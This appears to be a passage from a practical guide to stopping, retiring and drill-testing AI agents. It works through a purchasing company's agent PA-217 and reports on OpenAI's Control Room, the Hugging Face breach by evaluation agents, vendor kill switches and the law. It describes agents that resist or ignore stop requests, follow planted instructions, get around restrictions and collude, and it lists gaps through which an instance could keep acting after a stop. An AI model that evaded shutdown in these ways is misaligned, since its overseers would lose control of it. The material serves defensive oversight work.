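A company that gives tokens to a vendor's agent should be able to revoke them itself, without waiting for the vendor. It still has to find out that something is wrong, so it can require prompt notice in its contract and watch its own logs for unusual downloads. After a breach like this one, it should search those logs from the date of the first possible misuse, here 8 August. A search starting from the revocation on 20 August would have missed everything the attackers did.

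The data exposed at Cloudflare included 104 API tokens, credentials that programs use to access its services. None of them were derived from Drift's grant, so revoking that grant left them all valid, and tracing every delegation from it would not have found them. A company can find such credentials only by searching the exposed data, and it has to replace each one separately.

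## Stopping a running agent

After the company has revoked PA-217's grant and replaced the keys it could read, the instance is still running. It can make plans, write to its memory, call any service that has not yet received the revocation, and use any credential that staff overlooked. The company therefore also has to stop the instance. There are at least five ways to do this, and each leaves something running.

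### Five kinds of stop

Suppose the company decides at 12:30 to stop PA-217. The agent is in the middle of a supplier search, its two sub-agents are running in their own containers, and a payment it started is queued until 18:00.

The company could ask the agent to stop. The request becomes part of the text the model reads, so it has no effect until the harness next calls the model. Even then, the model may finish its current step first, misread the request, or follow a planted instruction instead. If the agent does stop, its sub-agents keep running unless somebody tells them to stop too.

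Ending the process is more reliable. The cloud platform shuts down the container running the harness, so the harness makes no more calls. But sub-agents keep running in their own containers, as does any script the agent started on another machine. Many platforms also restart a program that ends unexpectedly, and a harness that saves its progress may resume where it stopped, so the company has to block the restart too. Ending the process also doesn't revoke the agent's token, so anyone with a copy can still use it.

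The service that runs the model can stop producing output for PA-217, so the agent cannot choose new actions. But the harness is ordinary software and keeps running. It may carry out tool calls the model has already requested, retry calls that failed, or switch to a backup model if its developers set one up.

If the gateway refuses PA-217's tool calls, the model keeps producing plans and the company keeps paying for them. The agent receives each refusal as an error message, so it may try a different tool or supplier. Calls that bypass the gateway, like those from last spring's trial installation, still go through.

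Cutting the network connection blocks both model output and tool calls if the model and the tools are on other machines. The process can still change files on its own machine. Some firewalls apply new rules only to new connections, so connections already open may stay open. Cutting the network also interrupts the harness's logs unless the company leaves a route open for them.

Stopping the agent in any of these ways does not affect the 18:00 payment, because the payment service already has it. Staff have to put the payment queue on hold separately, as they would after a revocation.

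In most cases, the company should first block the agent's tool calls and model output. It can do this at a few central points, and the program's memory stays intact for investigators. It can then copy that memory, end the process and prevent it from restarting.

### Why a stop should not depend on the agent

A request to stop is useful when an instance is stale or orphaned, because the agent can finish a step and leave its work in order. The company might allow two minutes for that and then stop the instance from outside, regardless of the agent's reply. With a rogue instance, asking only delays the shutdown. Santos-Grueiro found that even a plain notice doesn't reliably restrain weaker models.

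Developers sometimes instead have the harness check a stop setting before each step. This doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but an instance with an old harness may lack the check, and anyone who controls the machine can remove it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether agents that have escaped their boundaries could also turn off a kill switch. That would be much harder if the switch were in a separate service and neither the agent nor its harness had a credential for changing it.

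### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced a stop of this kind for its own research on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which its researchers run models and stops them by refusing model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, gives the outline:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests a unique ID from Control Room. If a model acts as an agent in the job, the job also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
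2. Each time the job needs model output, it sends its ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. After a stop order, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its further requests.

If Control Room is unavailable, the engines reject all requests. This rule already covered research on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, since those would never request authorisation.

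OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because research jobs are decentralised and their code changes often, while model output passes through a few uniform pieces of software. The purchasing company could do the same, because its 1,200 harnesses may differ in age and configuration but perhaps reach a model through only one or two routes.

OpenAI states that a job can make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The delay occurs because the engines reuse stored authorisations, much as the purchasing company's gateway does. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

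The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's own process may continue after the stop, without access to model output. A command the agent issued before the stop could therefore still be running. The 35-second limit applies only to research. OpenAI serves its customers from more centralised systems, which have their own means of taking a model down.

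The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. According to CIOL, the company has published no independent measurements, and no data on how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. Raj's article follows OpenAI's page closely, so it isn't independent confirmation. The design is plausible, and 35 seconds is a believable lifetime for a stored authorisation, but nobody outside the company has shown that the limit holds when many jobs need stopping at once or part of the network has failed.

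### Four parts of the response time

The time from the start of a problem to its end has four parts:

response time = detection + decision + propagation + completion.

| Part | Ends when | How the purchasing company can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A monitor or a person raises an alert | Watch the gateway for unusual calls |
| Decision | Someone orders the stop | Name the person who decides, and set a deadline |
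| Propagation | Every enforcement point refuses the instance | Send the order to each point, and store decisions for less time |
| Completion | Nothing the agent started can still take effect | Hold queues, and ask outside services about open requests |

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how long the decision to stop a run can take. A monitoring system flagged a research run about 15 minutes after the model did something it should not have, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether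 it should have been stopped".

A technical fault started the delay. A person was looking at the alert within minutes, but the run continued for hours because it was unclear what should happen. Control Room would have helped by giving the monitor and the reviewer a working stop. If the reviewer had still needed two and a half hours to order it, the 35 seconds would have been less than half a percent of the total.

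The same arithmetic applies to purchasing. If the gateway limits an instance to one $500 order a minute, the instance can commit $75,000 if the decision to stop it takes 150 minutes, and can place one more order in the 35 seconds the stop takes to propagate. Making the decision in 10 minutes would save up to $70,000, while instant propagation would save at most $500.

The simplest way to speed up decisions about stopping an agent is to set a default. The company could have the gateway pause an instance as soon as there is a serious alert, then stop it completely unless someone shows within 10 minutes that the alert is false. Without this default, the agent keeps running when the reviewer is unsure or away.

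Faster detection takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring of its research adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work requires, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That estimate comes from research on the most capable models, and a company whose agents buy pump parts can start with signals that take less computation to check. In an interview with IT Brew, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests routing agents' calls through a gateway and looking for sudden jumps in the call rate, unusually large downloads and repeated refusals of permission.

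### A graduated response

An early alert is often wrong or unclear, and a complete stop destroys work. When the company has time, it can respond in steps:

1. **Pause.** The harness starts no new step, and the gateway refuses any call that arrives anyway. Staff put queued jobs on hold.
2. **Remove write access.** If the investigation will take longer than a few minutes, the agent may go back to searching and comparing prices, but it can't place orders, make payments, send messages or delegate.
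3. **Stop.** The company refuses all tool calls and model output, ends the process, blocks the restart, and does the same for the sub-agents.
4. **Preserve records.** Staff keep the instance's context, memory, logs, pending requests and version numbers, along with the time of each step in the response.

The fourth step has to begin before the third is complete, because once the platform deletes a container, anything the harness held only in memory is gone. A pause is a good moment to make the copy, because nothing is changing. Investigators should work from the copy, and they shouldn't ask the agent to explain its actions in the original session, since its answers would add to the record they are trying to preserve.

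OpenAI uses a pause as the first step for models that work on long tasks. A monitor follows the whole session, not only single actions, and looks for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue after a false alarm. This suits tasks the user understands. In the purchasing company, a buyer could judge an odd choice of supplier, but probably not a strange pattern of network requests. The company should send alerts about network requests to its security staff.

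Read access can be dangerous too. PA-217 could leak confidential prices by including them in search terms it sends to an outside website. If the company suspects such a leak, removing write access would have to include blocking every request to an outside address.

The company should skip the first two steps and stop an instance immediately when:

- the next action could do harm that nobody can reverse, such as sending out a price list or changing a supplier's bank details
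- the instance has already got around a restriction, because it may get around the pause as well
- staff can't tell which of the agent's permissions are affected.

If the agent is in the middle of an operation that would be worse half done, staff may let it reach the next checkpoint before stopping it, but only if they know what the operation is. Copying records should never delay a stop while harm continues, so in that case the company refuses the agent's calls first and copies the records afterwards. Making this copy is another reason to leave the process running briefly.

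When staff don't know how many instances are involved, they may have to stop agents broadly first and decide afterwards which can resume. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after agents in one of its internal evaluations had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused its most advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored code execution in a more limited and secure form, then examined each research job separately. Some jobs resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. OpenAI says the work of meeting its stricter security standards, including this pause, caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

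The purchasing company could decide in advance which limited service to restore first in a similar case. Catalogue searches and orders from a short list of long-standing suppliers would cover much of the daily work at little risk.

### What three commercial products stop

Several vendors sell a "kill switch" for agents, but the products act at different points.

Okta, whose software manages logins and permissions, uses the term for a manual procedure in Okta for AI Agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing ones keep working until the administrator revokes them or they expire, which can take up to an hour at the purchasing company. As of June 2026, alerts and policy violations couldn't trigger the procedure automatically, although Okta planned to add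 this. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual steps.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a gateway between agents and the models they use. One policy checks for signs of a rogue agent, such as leaked personal data or planted instructions. A second policy blocks an agent after a person reviews the evidence and decides to quarantine it. Staff can reverse the quarantine, and an audit log records who ordered it. MuleSoft says quarantine "stops the agent from acting", but the block applies only at model proxies (the gateway's routes to a model) where an administrator has installed the second policy. Quarantine does not affect PA-217's process or tokens, and the agent can continue if it can reach a model by another route.

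CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, announced its AI Kill Switch in November 2026. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports, based on the press release, that security staff can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from restarting and cut its access to their company's network. This is the widest coverage of the three. But the press release is weaker evidence than documentation because it doesn't give the conditions under which each function works.

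| | Okta | MuleSoft | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tokens | Stops them | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Existing tokens | Valid until they expire, unless revoked | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| Model output | Not covered | Refuses it at protected proxies | Ends with the process |
| The agent's process | Keeps running | Keeps running | Ends, and can't restart |
| Network access | Not covered | Not covered | Cuts access to the company's network |
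| Jobs other services have accepted | Continue | Continue | Continue |

The last row follows from where the products act, and the vendors don't discuss it. A company could fill most of the other gaps by combining products, but in an emergency it would then have to give several orders through different screens, perhaps with different names for the same agent.

MuleSoft's two policies also depend on correct configuration. Each contains a rule for reading an agent's identity from its token, and if the rules differ, staff may flag one identity and block another. An administrator can also enter identities by hand, but the gateway compares them character for character, so a typing error leaves the agent running. If an administrator adds no detection rules, the first policy passes every request and detects nothing. By default, it also waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same agent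 and kind of problem. A reviewer who misses the first alert may not see another for 360 calls, so the company would do well to shorten that interval for agents that can spend money.

Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying in time which agent to stop, and proving afterwards what it did. Mitiga sells detection and investigation, so Parnes has a commercial reason to stress them, but OpenAI's September incident supports the point about timing.

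### Who may order a stop

The person who notices a problem often lacks the authority to interrupt other people's work, and the person with the authority may be asleep. The company can avoid this by making small stops easy and large ones harder:

| Stop | Who may order it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one instance | Any buyer, or a monitoring system | The owner receives notice at once |
| Stop one agent and its sub-agents | The owner or the security officer on duty | Someone else reviews it the same day |
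| Stop a group, such as all agents on the pump overhaul | The security officer on duty | The head of purchasing receives notice at once |
| Stop all 1,200 instances | Two named people, with deputies for nights and holidays | Management reviews it afterwards |

Nobody should be blamed for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, or the next person will hesitate to stop an agent. Restarting an agent should require more authority than stopping it. The next section covers the conditions for a restart, along with the retirement of agents.

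IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should stop an agent that is part of purchased software. The vendor can end the process and refuse model output, while the customer can only refuse the agent's requests at its own services and withdraw the tokens it has issued. The contract should therefore name a contact who answers at night and set a deadline for the vendor to act. It should also require the vendor to notify the customer when it stops an agent for its own reasons, so that the customer doesn't waste time looking for a fault.

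Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, told IT Brew that a universal off switch for AI is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He recommends that companies control their own agents and keep other people's out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert suggests dividing agents into small local groups and using a cloud platform's existing controls to revoke their access. This also helps with a graduated response, because staff can stop the pump overhaul without affecting office supplies.

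### Accidental and malicious stops

Stopping agents can itself cause an incident. A staff member might select the wrong group, or disable an authorisation server that other agents also use. The screen should show how many instances an order will affect before anyone confirms it. Someone who meant to stop three instances is unlikely to overlook the warning "This will stop 1,200 instances".

An attacker who gains the right to stop agents can halt purchasing, or stop a monitoring agent shortly before attacking something else. The company should require a strong login for the stop function, alert several people whenever someone uses it, and give no agent the right to stop its own monitor. It also needs a way to stop agents when the normal login system is down, such as sealed credentials that two people must open together.

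Attackers can also exploit false alarms. If a detector stops every agent that reads suspicious text, anyone who can place such text on a popular supplier's website can stop much of the fleet. An automatic stop should therefore begin by pausing a single instance, and the system should call in a person if it pauses an unusual number of instances within a few minutes.

A service that fails closed creates a similar weakness. The Insider reports that OpenAI's engines refuse requests when Control Room is down, whether because of a fault or an attack, so disabling it would halt research. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail. The purchasing company could run two copies of its authorisation service in different places and keep a list of the orders that buyers must place by hand if both are down.

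### What a stop costs

Suppose again that an idle instance costs the company 20 cents a minute, while a misbehaving one can place a $500 order every minute. If p is the probability that PA-217 is misbehaving, stopping it is worthwhile when

500p > 0.20,

which means p > 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. On these figures, the company should stop a single instance on slight suspicion.

If staff suspect one of the 1,200 instances but can't tell which, stopping them all costs $240 a minute and is worthwhile only if p is above 48%. If the same planted instruction may have reached 20 instances, the potential loss rises to $10,000 a minute, and the threshold for stopping all 1,200 falls to 2.4%. An early stop is much easier to justify when staff can tell instances apart, because they can stop the suspect ones without halting everyone else's work.

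The 20-cent figure covers very different cases. Most orders can wait a day, but a maintenance crew with an open pump may be waiting for seals. Other software may also depend on the agents. After a stop, a planning system that schedules repairs from their delivery dates may keep using the last dates it received. IT Brew lists disruption to critical services among the main obstacles to shutting down AI systems. The register should therefore record which services depend on each agent, and the stop procedure should notify them that the agent's data are no longer current.

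Stopping the whole fleet would hold up about 500 orders an hour. Buyers can't place that many by hand, so the company has to decide in advance which ones to place first.

### Legal duties to be able to stop an AI system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no maximum time for a stop.

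These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Agents that buy pump parts are probably not high-risk under the Act, but similar agents used to select job applicants probably would be.

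The "safe state" is a useful standard even where the law doesn't apply. If a company stops an agent but leaves money reserved, an order half placed and a sub-agent running, the system is not in a safe state.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the heads of the Commerce Department and national intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow down or switch off a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

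The bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others would be covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

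Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The breach began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If the House does not, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it. Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reports that Kennedy planned to introduce his bill in the Senate in mid-September, but that senators expected no early progress on it or on two other AI bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New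 Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports interest in both parties but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

The purchasing company would fall far below the bill's thresholds, but its agents may run on a model that exceeds them. If the government ordered the developer to shut that model down, all 1,200 instances would stop receiving model output at once, but their harnesses, tokens and queued payments would remain.

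## Retiring an agent and testing that it has stopped

Stopping an agent leaves its harness, tokens and queued payments in place, which is useful if staff plan to restart it. When the purchasing company no longer needs the agent, it has to remove these too. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. If the company only revokes access, the agent's identity may stay registered and trusted by other systems, so it remains a dormant threat.

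### The order of a planned retirement

The pump overhaul ends on 30 November, and PA-217 and its two sub-agents should end with it. In an emergency, the company cuts access first and deals with the queue afterwards. Here it has time to finish the work, which requires valid credentials, so revocation comes later:

1. **Map the dependencies.** Staff list what the agent can reach, what it has started and who relies on its results.
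2. **Name a replacement.** A buyer or another agent takes over the remaining duties on a fixed date.
3. **Stop new work.** The gateway refuses new tasks for PA-217, and the issuer no longer lets it delegate.
4. **Drain or cancel the queue.** Each open job finishes, moves to the replacement or ends.
5. **Revoke the credentials.** This includes keys and tokens that outside services have issued.
6. **Remove schedules and triggers.** Nothing should start work in the agent's name.
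7. **Keep the records.** Staff copy the logs, memory and settings, and only then delete the instance.
8. **Block re-creation.** The agent comes out of every deployment script and template.
9. **Watch for further calls.** Any call under the old identity means that staff have missed something.

For the first step, Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days of activity (IT Brew, *How to decommission an AI agent*). That period will include any weekly or monthly job, but a quarterly job has only about a two-in-three chance of appearing, so staff should also read the job schedules. In a workshop presentation, Saul (2026), who manages incident response for Amazon Web Services customers, advises cataloguing an AI system's identities before an incident: the roles its software runs under, API keys, service accounts, chains of trust between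 services, and delegation tokens.

A replacement needs its own grant. If it takes over PA-217's credentials, the company can't revoke them. The replacement should also start from the company's records of orders and quotes, not from PA-217's notes.

Most of PA-217's open orders will finish within days, but one $450 payment isn't due until 15 December. The finance department should take over that payment under its own authority before the company revokes G-217, the grant that authorizes it. Otherwise, a payment service that checks the grant will block payment of a legitimate invoice.

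Any trigger that starts a task when an agent stops sending a regular signal has to be removed before step 5. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with test environments for agents, gives a program like this as an example. The purchasing company might have one that launches a new copy of PA-217 after three missed check-ins. Revoking the agent's credentials could stop its check-ins, and the program would then launch a new copy.

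Advice differs on whether to keep a retired agent's records. Bourgault would deactivate the agent without fully removing it, and archive its prompts, knowledge articles and guardrails in case the company needs it back. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight told IT Brew that staff should clean up the agent's artifacts almost "as if the agent never existed". The company can satisfy both by keeping one archived copy that no running agent can read and deleting everything else. It has to make the copy before deleting anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends isolating unsafe material and recording where it came from before deleting it, because deletion can destroy evidence investigators need. The places it lists to check for such material include summaries, search indexes, cached plans and files shared with other agents.

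To block re-creation, the company should mark the register entry as retired rather than delete it, and never reuse the name PA-217. It can then trace a late call directly to the agent and its former owner. If some jobs run quarterly, it has to watch for such calls for slightly more than three months.

### Why deletion should come late

Suppose a member of staff starts by deleting PA-217's container and register entry. The API key a supplier issued to the agent still works, because the supplier doesn't know about the deletion. The agent's refresh token may be valid for another 30 days. Pocknell says that an agent with an identity in Entra, Microsoft's login system, may also have access to Google Cloud because Google Cloud is set to accept Entra's tokens, and that somebody has to remove that setting separately.

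Deletion also removes the register entry that connected the key to an agent, a purpose and a buyer, which staff need to find these credentials. A security officer who comes across the key later can't tell what will break without it, and may leave it alone to be safe. *Untracked Agent Decommissioning*, an entry in the vendor Pillar Security's catalogue of risks, gives an illustrative case in which a company retires a pilot agent but its identity, tool connections and nightly task stay active for months.

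An agent that shares credentials needs its own identity before a company can retire it properly. Kovrr, which sells cyber-risk software, suggests finding such agents by asking whether disabling each one would lock out a person.

### Three claims about a stopped agent

A report that PA-217 "has stopped" can mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence: somebody sent the stop order, services now refuse the agent, or nothing it started can still take effect.

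| Claim | Evidence it needs | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The order was sent | A record of the order with its time, and a confirmation from each recipient | The agent and its sub-agents keep working |
| Access is refused | A refused test call at every service | A service completes work it accepted earlier |
| No effect is still to come | An account of every queue, schedule, message in transit and open outside request | A service missing from the list completes a job |

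Confirmation of a cancellation doesn't prove that the work has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* gives the example of two common standards, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. In both, cancellation is a request that relies on the other side's cooperation, so the paper treats an acknowledgement as showing only that the other side accepted the request or tried to carry it out.

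Software for building agents has the same weakness. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and found that none fully guaranteed that actions would stop when a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. In some, a tool completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation or timeout. The tests used no language model, so the fault lay in the frameworks. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must approve each action. It blocked all the failures in the tests, but it can't block an action that bypasses the gate.

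To prove the second claim, staff need to test with a token that has not yet expired, because a service would refuse an expired token whether or not it had received the revocation. They also have to test each service separately, since one may have missed a message that the others received.

The third claim is the hardest to prove. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction, the Gulf News opinion article *AI's kill switch* advises checking whether the payment is pending, complete or still stoppable. Root-scoped quiescence, described in the section on revocation, is a strict version of this claim for one withdrawn authorisation.

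Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, treats the third claim as a matter of checking evidence. Its method, Bounded Agent Closure, groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a verifier then compares the evidence with a closure specification declared for the agent. The agent counts as closed if the evidence satisfies that specification. Closure therefore requires more than a revoked token, but how much more depends on the specification.

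The purchasing company could write a specification for PA-217 along these lines:

- **Authority:** no service accepts a token derived from G-217.
- **Execution:** no process, sub-agent or queued job is left.
- **Commitment:** every order and payment has a known outcome.
- **Operational state:** no schedule, trigger or saved setting can restart the agent.

A verifier of this kind doesn't stop anything or collect the evidence. If the specification leaves out a haulage firm where PA-217 has a sub-agent, the evidence could satisfy the specification while that sub-agent keeps booking lorries.

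The company also needs to be able to tell whether the retired agent caused a later event. Suppose a service receives a delivery booking on 3 December. If the booking record contains G-217, or a token that the issuer's records trace to G-217, then PA-217 made the booking and the retirement was incomplete. A key shared by several agents would not show which of them made the booking. The services have to store these identifiers while the agent is still working, because staff can't reconstruct them afterwards.

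### A stand-down drill for the pump overhaul agents

A stand-down drill tests whether agents ordered to stop have no access and are doing nothing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion article, argues that organisations must run the drill on agents working as a team. It cites the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Testing agents one at a time would reveal little about such a group.

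Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* suggests a test in which an agent makes several harmless, simulated changes, with a notification to a supplier pending and an account update in the queue. Halfway through, staff withdraw the agent's permission. They then check independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded all of this.

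The purchasing company could adapt this as follows:

- **10:00.** Staff start ten test agents with two sub-agents each, 30 instances in all. They use the same software, token settings and services as the real agents, but the ordering service discards their orders.
- **10:05.** One agent delegates freight bookings to a further sub-agent, which the haulage firm runs with simulated bookings.
- **10:15.** The payment queue holds ten $1 payments to the company's own account, due at 11:00. A catalogue search is due to run at 11:30.
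- **10:20.** The security officer on duty orders the group to stop, using the normal procedure.
- **12:30.** Staff stop watching. A token from 10:20 could last until 11:20, and an outside issuer might exchange it just before then for another 60-minute token.

The people measuring the result should use the services' own logs rather than the control plane's screen. They should also check those logs before the stop, when 30 instances making six calls a minute each should produce about 180 entries a minute. If the logs show only 150, some calls are going somewhere that isn't being monitored, and a lack of log entries after 10:20 would be weak evidence that the instances had stopped.

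The company should set the pass criteria before the test, based on known delays. For example, its gateway reuses decisions for up to 5 minutes, so some searches may continue for that long. The last column gives a plausible failed result.

| Measure | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last accepted order or payment request | At most 1 minute | 41 seconds |
| Time to the last accepted call of any kind | At most 5 minutes | 45 minutes |
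| Sub-agents still active after 10 minutes | 0 | 1 |
| Queued payments released | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Services not checked | 0 of 20 | 1 |

The control plane correctly reported at 10:21 that all 30 instances had stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military systems, describes a similar hypothetical failure. An operator suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments and receives confirmation, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service.

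### Tracing the cause of a failed drill

Staff should start with each unwanted event and trace it back to the authority behind it. The haulage firm's log lists the last accepted call, at 11:05, under the freight sub-agent. The firm's issuer had created that sub-agent's token at 10:05 in exchange for one from the purchasing company. The purchasing company revoked everything in its own register, but the freight sub-agent was listed only in the haulage firm's register. Liu and colleagues found this gap in revocation confined to one organisation.

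This fault explains both the late call and the surviving sub-agent. The sub-agent lost its access at 11:05 only because its token expired, and it could have made 270 calls after the stop order. The company has to send its revocations to the haulage firm's issuer and list the freight sub-agent in its own register.

The two payments had a different cause. When the company ordered the stop, the payment service held the eight payments that carried one of the test group's grant identifiers. The other two had failed at the first attempt because of a network fault, and a separate program had resubmitted them under its own identity, without the original identifier. That program needs to copy the original grant identifier into every retry.

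The unchecked service is an old catalogue system whose log doesn't distinguish between callers. It may have refused the agents correctly, but nobody can tell, so the company should record the result as unknown. The company can improve the log or stop giving agents access to that system.

After the repairs, the company repeats the drill. Even if none of the ten payments is released this time, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence and assuming each payment has the same independent chance of being released. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 payments with no releases. But faults like the one in the retry program affect every payment of a certain kind, so ten payments that reach the queue in ten different ways are a better test than 60 identical ones.

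For agents that a vendor runs, Tsipursky suggests that an outside evaluator verify that access ends, even when the vendor reports no problems. He also recommends testing the agent by planting an instruction in a document it has to summarise. The company could combine the two tests. Shortly before the stop, it would plant a notice in a supplier's document claiming to extend the agents' permissions. After the stop, the services should still refuse the agents access.

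### Restarting after an unplanned stop

One of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity", covers recovery. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should confirm before a restart that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted outside addresses, shutdown mechanisms and other containment layers work. They should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. A purchasing company can follow the same order.

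Suppose the security officer stopped the pump overhaul agents because several followed an instruction planted on a supplier's website. Staff should test each control with something it should act on: a $501 order at the gateway, a request to an address not on the permitted list, a harmless event that should trigger the monitor, and a stop order for one test instance. If the planted instruction got past a control that was working as designed, staff should follow the practice's title and "strengthen" that control, not just restore it.

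The company should then issue new credentials under new grant identifiers and leave the old grants permanently blocked. If staff lifted the block, any forgotten queue entry or copied token would start working again. Keeping it in place also means that any attempt to use an old credential is a clear sign that something survived the stop. The agents should start in new sessions, since the old sessions may still contain the planted instruction.

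Some risks will remain, and a named person should accept them in writing. The record should include what the company still doesn't know, which limits apply in the meantime, when the acceptance expires and what would cause another stop. For example, suppose the haulage firm can't yet confirm that it refuses old tokens. The head of purchasing might accept that risk until 12 December, on condition that buyers make all freight bookings themselves. The security officer should write the list of open risks, because the head of purchasing has a strong interest in getting the agents back.

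Buyers should place all orders themselves until staff have found the cause of the incident. The first agents to return should be a small group with narrow permissions.

### How often to repeat a drill

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, but they don't say how often to hold them. A fault that appears at a random time between quarterly drills goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average, compared with about two weeks for monthly drills. The purchasing company could run a mostly automated drill on test agents every month. Once a quarter, it could include the outside companies and hold the drill at night, when deputies have to make the decisions.

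Test agents haven't had months to build up schedules, notes and sub-agents, so the company should also stop a group of real agents about once a year. If the drill idles 30 instances for 130 minutes, and each idle minute costs 20 cents per instance in late orders, the total is $780. Planned retirements provide similar evidence at little extra cost, since any call an agent makes after the last step shows that the shutdown missed something.

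Some changes should prompt a drill without waiting for the next date:

- Another service or outside company starts accepting the agents' tokens.
- The company changes its token issuer, its token lifetimes or how long the gateway reuses decisions.
- A new harness version changes how agents delegate, queue or retry work.
- The agents move to a new model, which may create more sub-agents or respond differently to refusals.
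- Different people become responsible for ordering a stop.
- A drill fails, or the company has an incident or a near-miss. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that caused no control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The company can limit some of these drills to the part that changed. A new catalogue service may need only a few test calls before and after a stop, but a new token issuer needs the full drill because it affects every agent.
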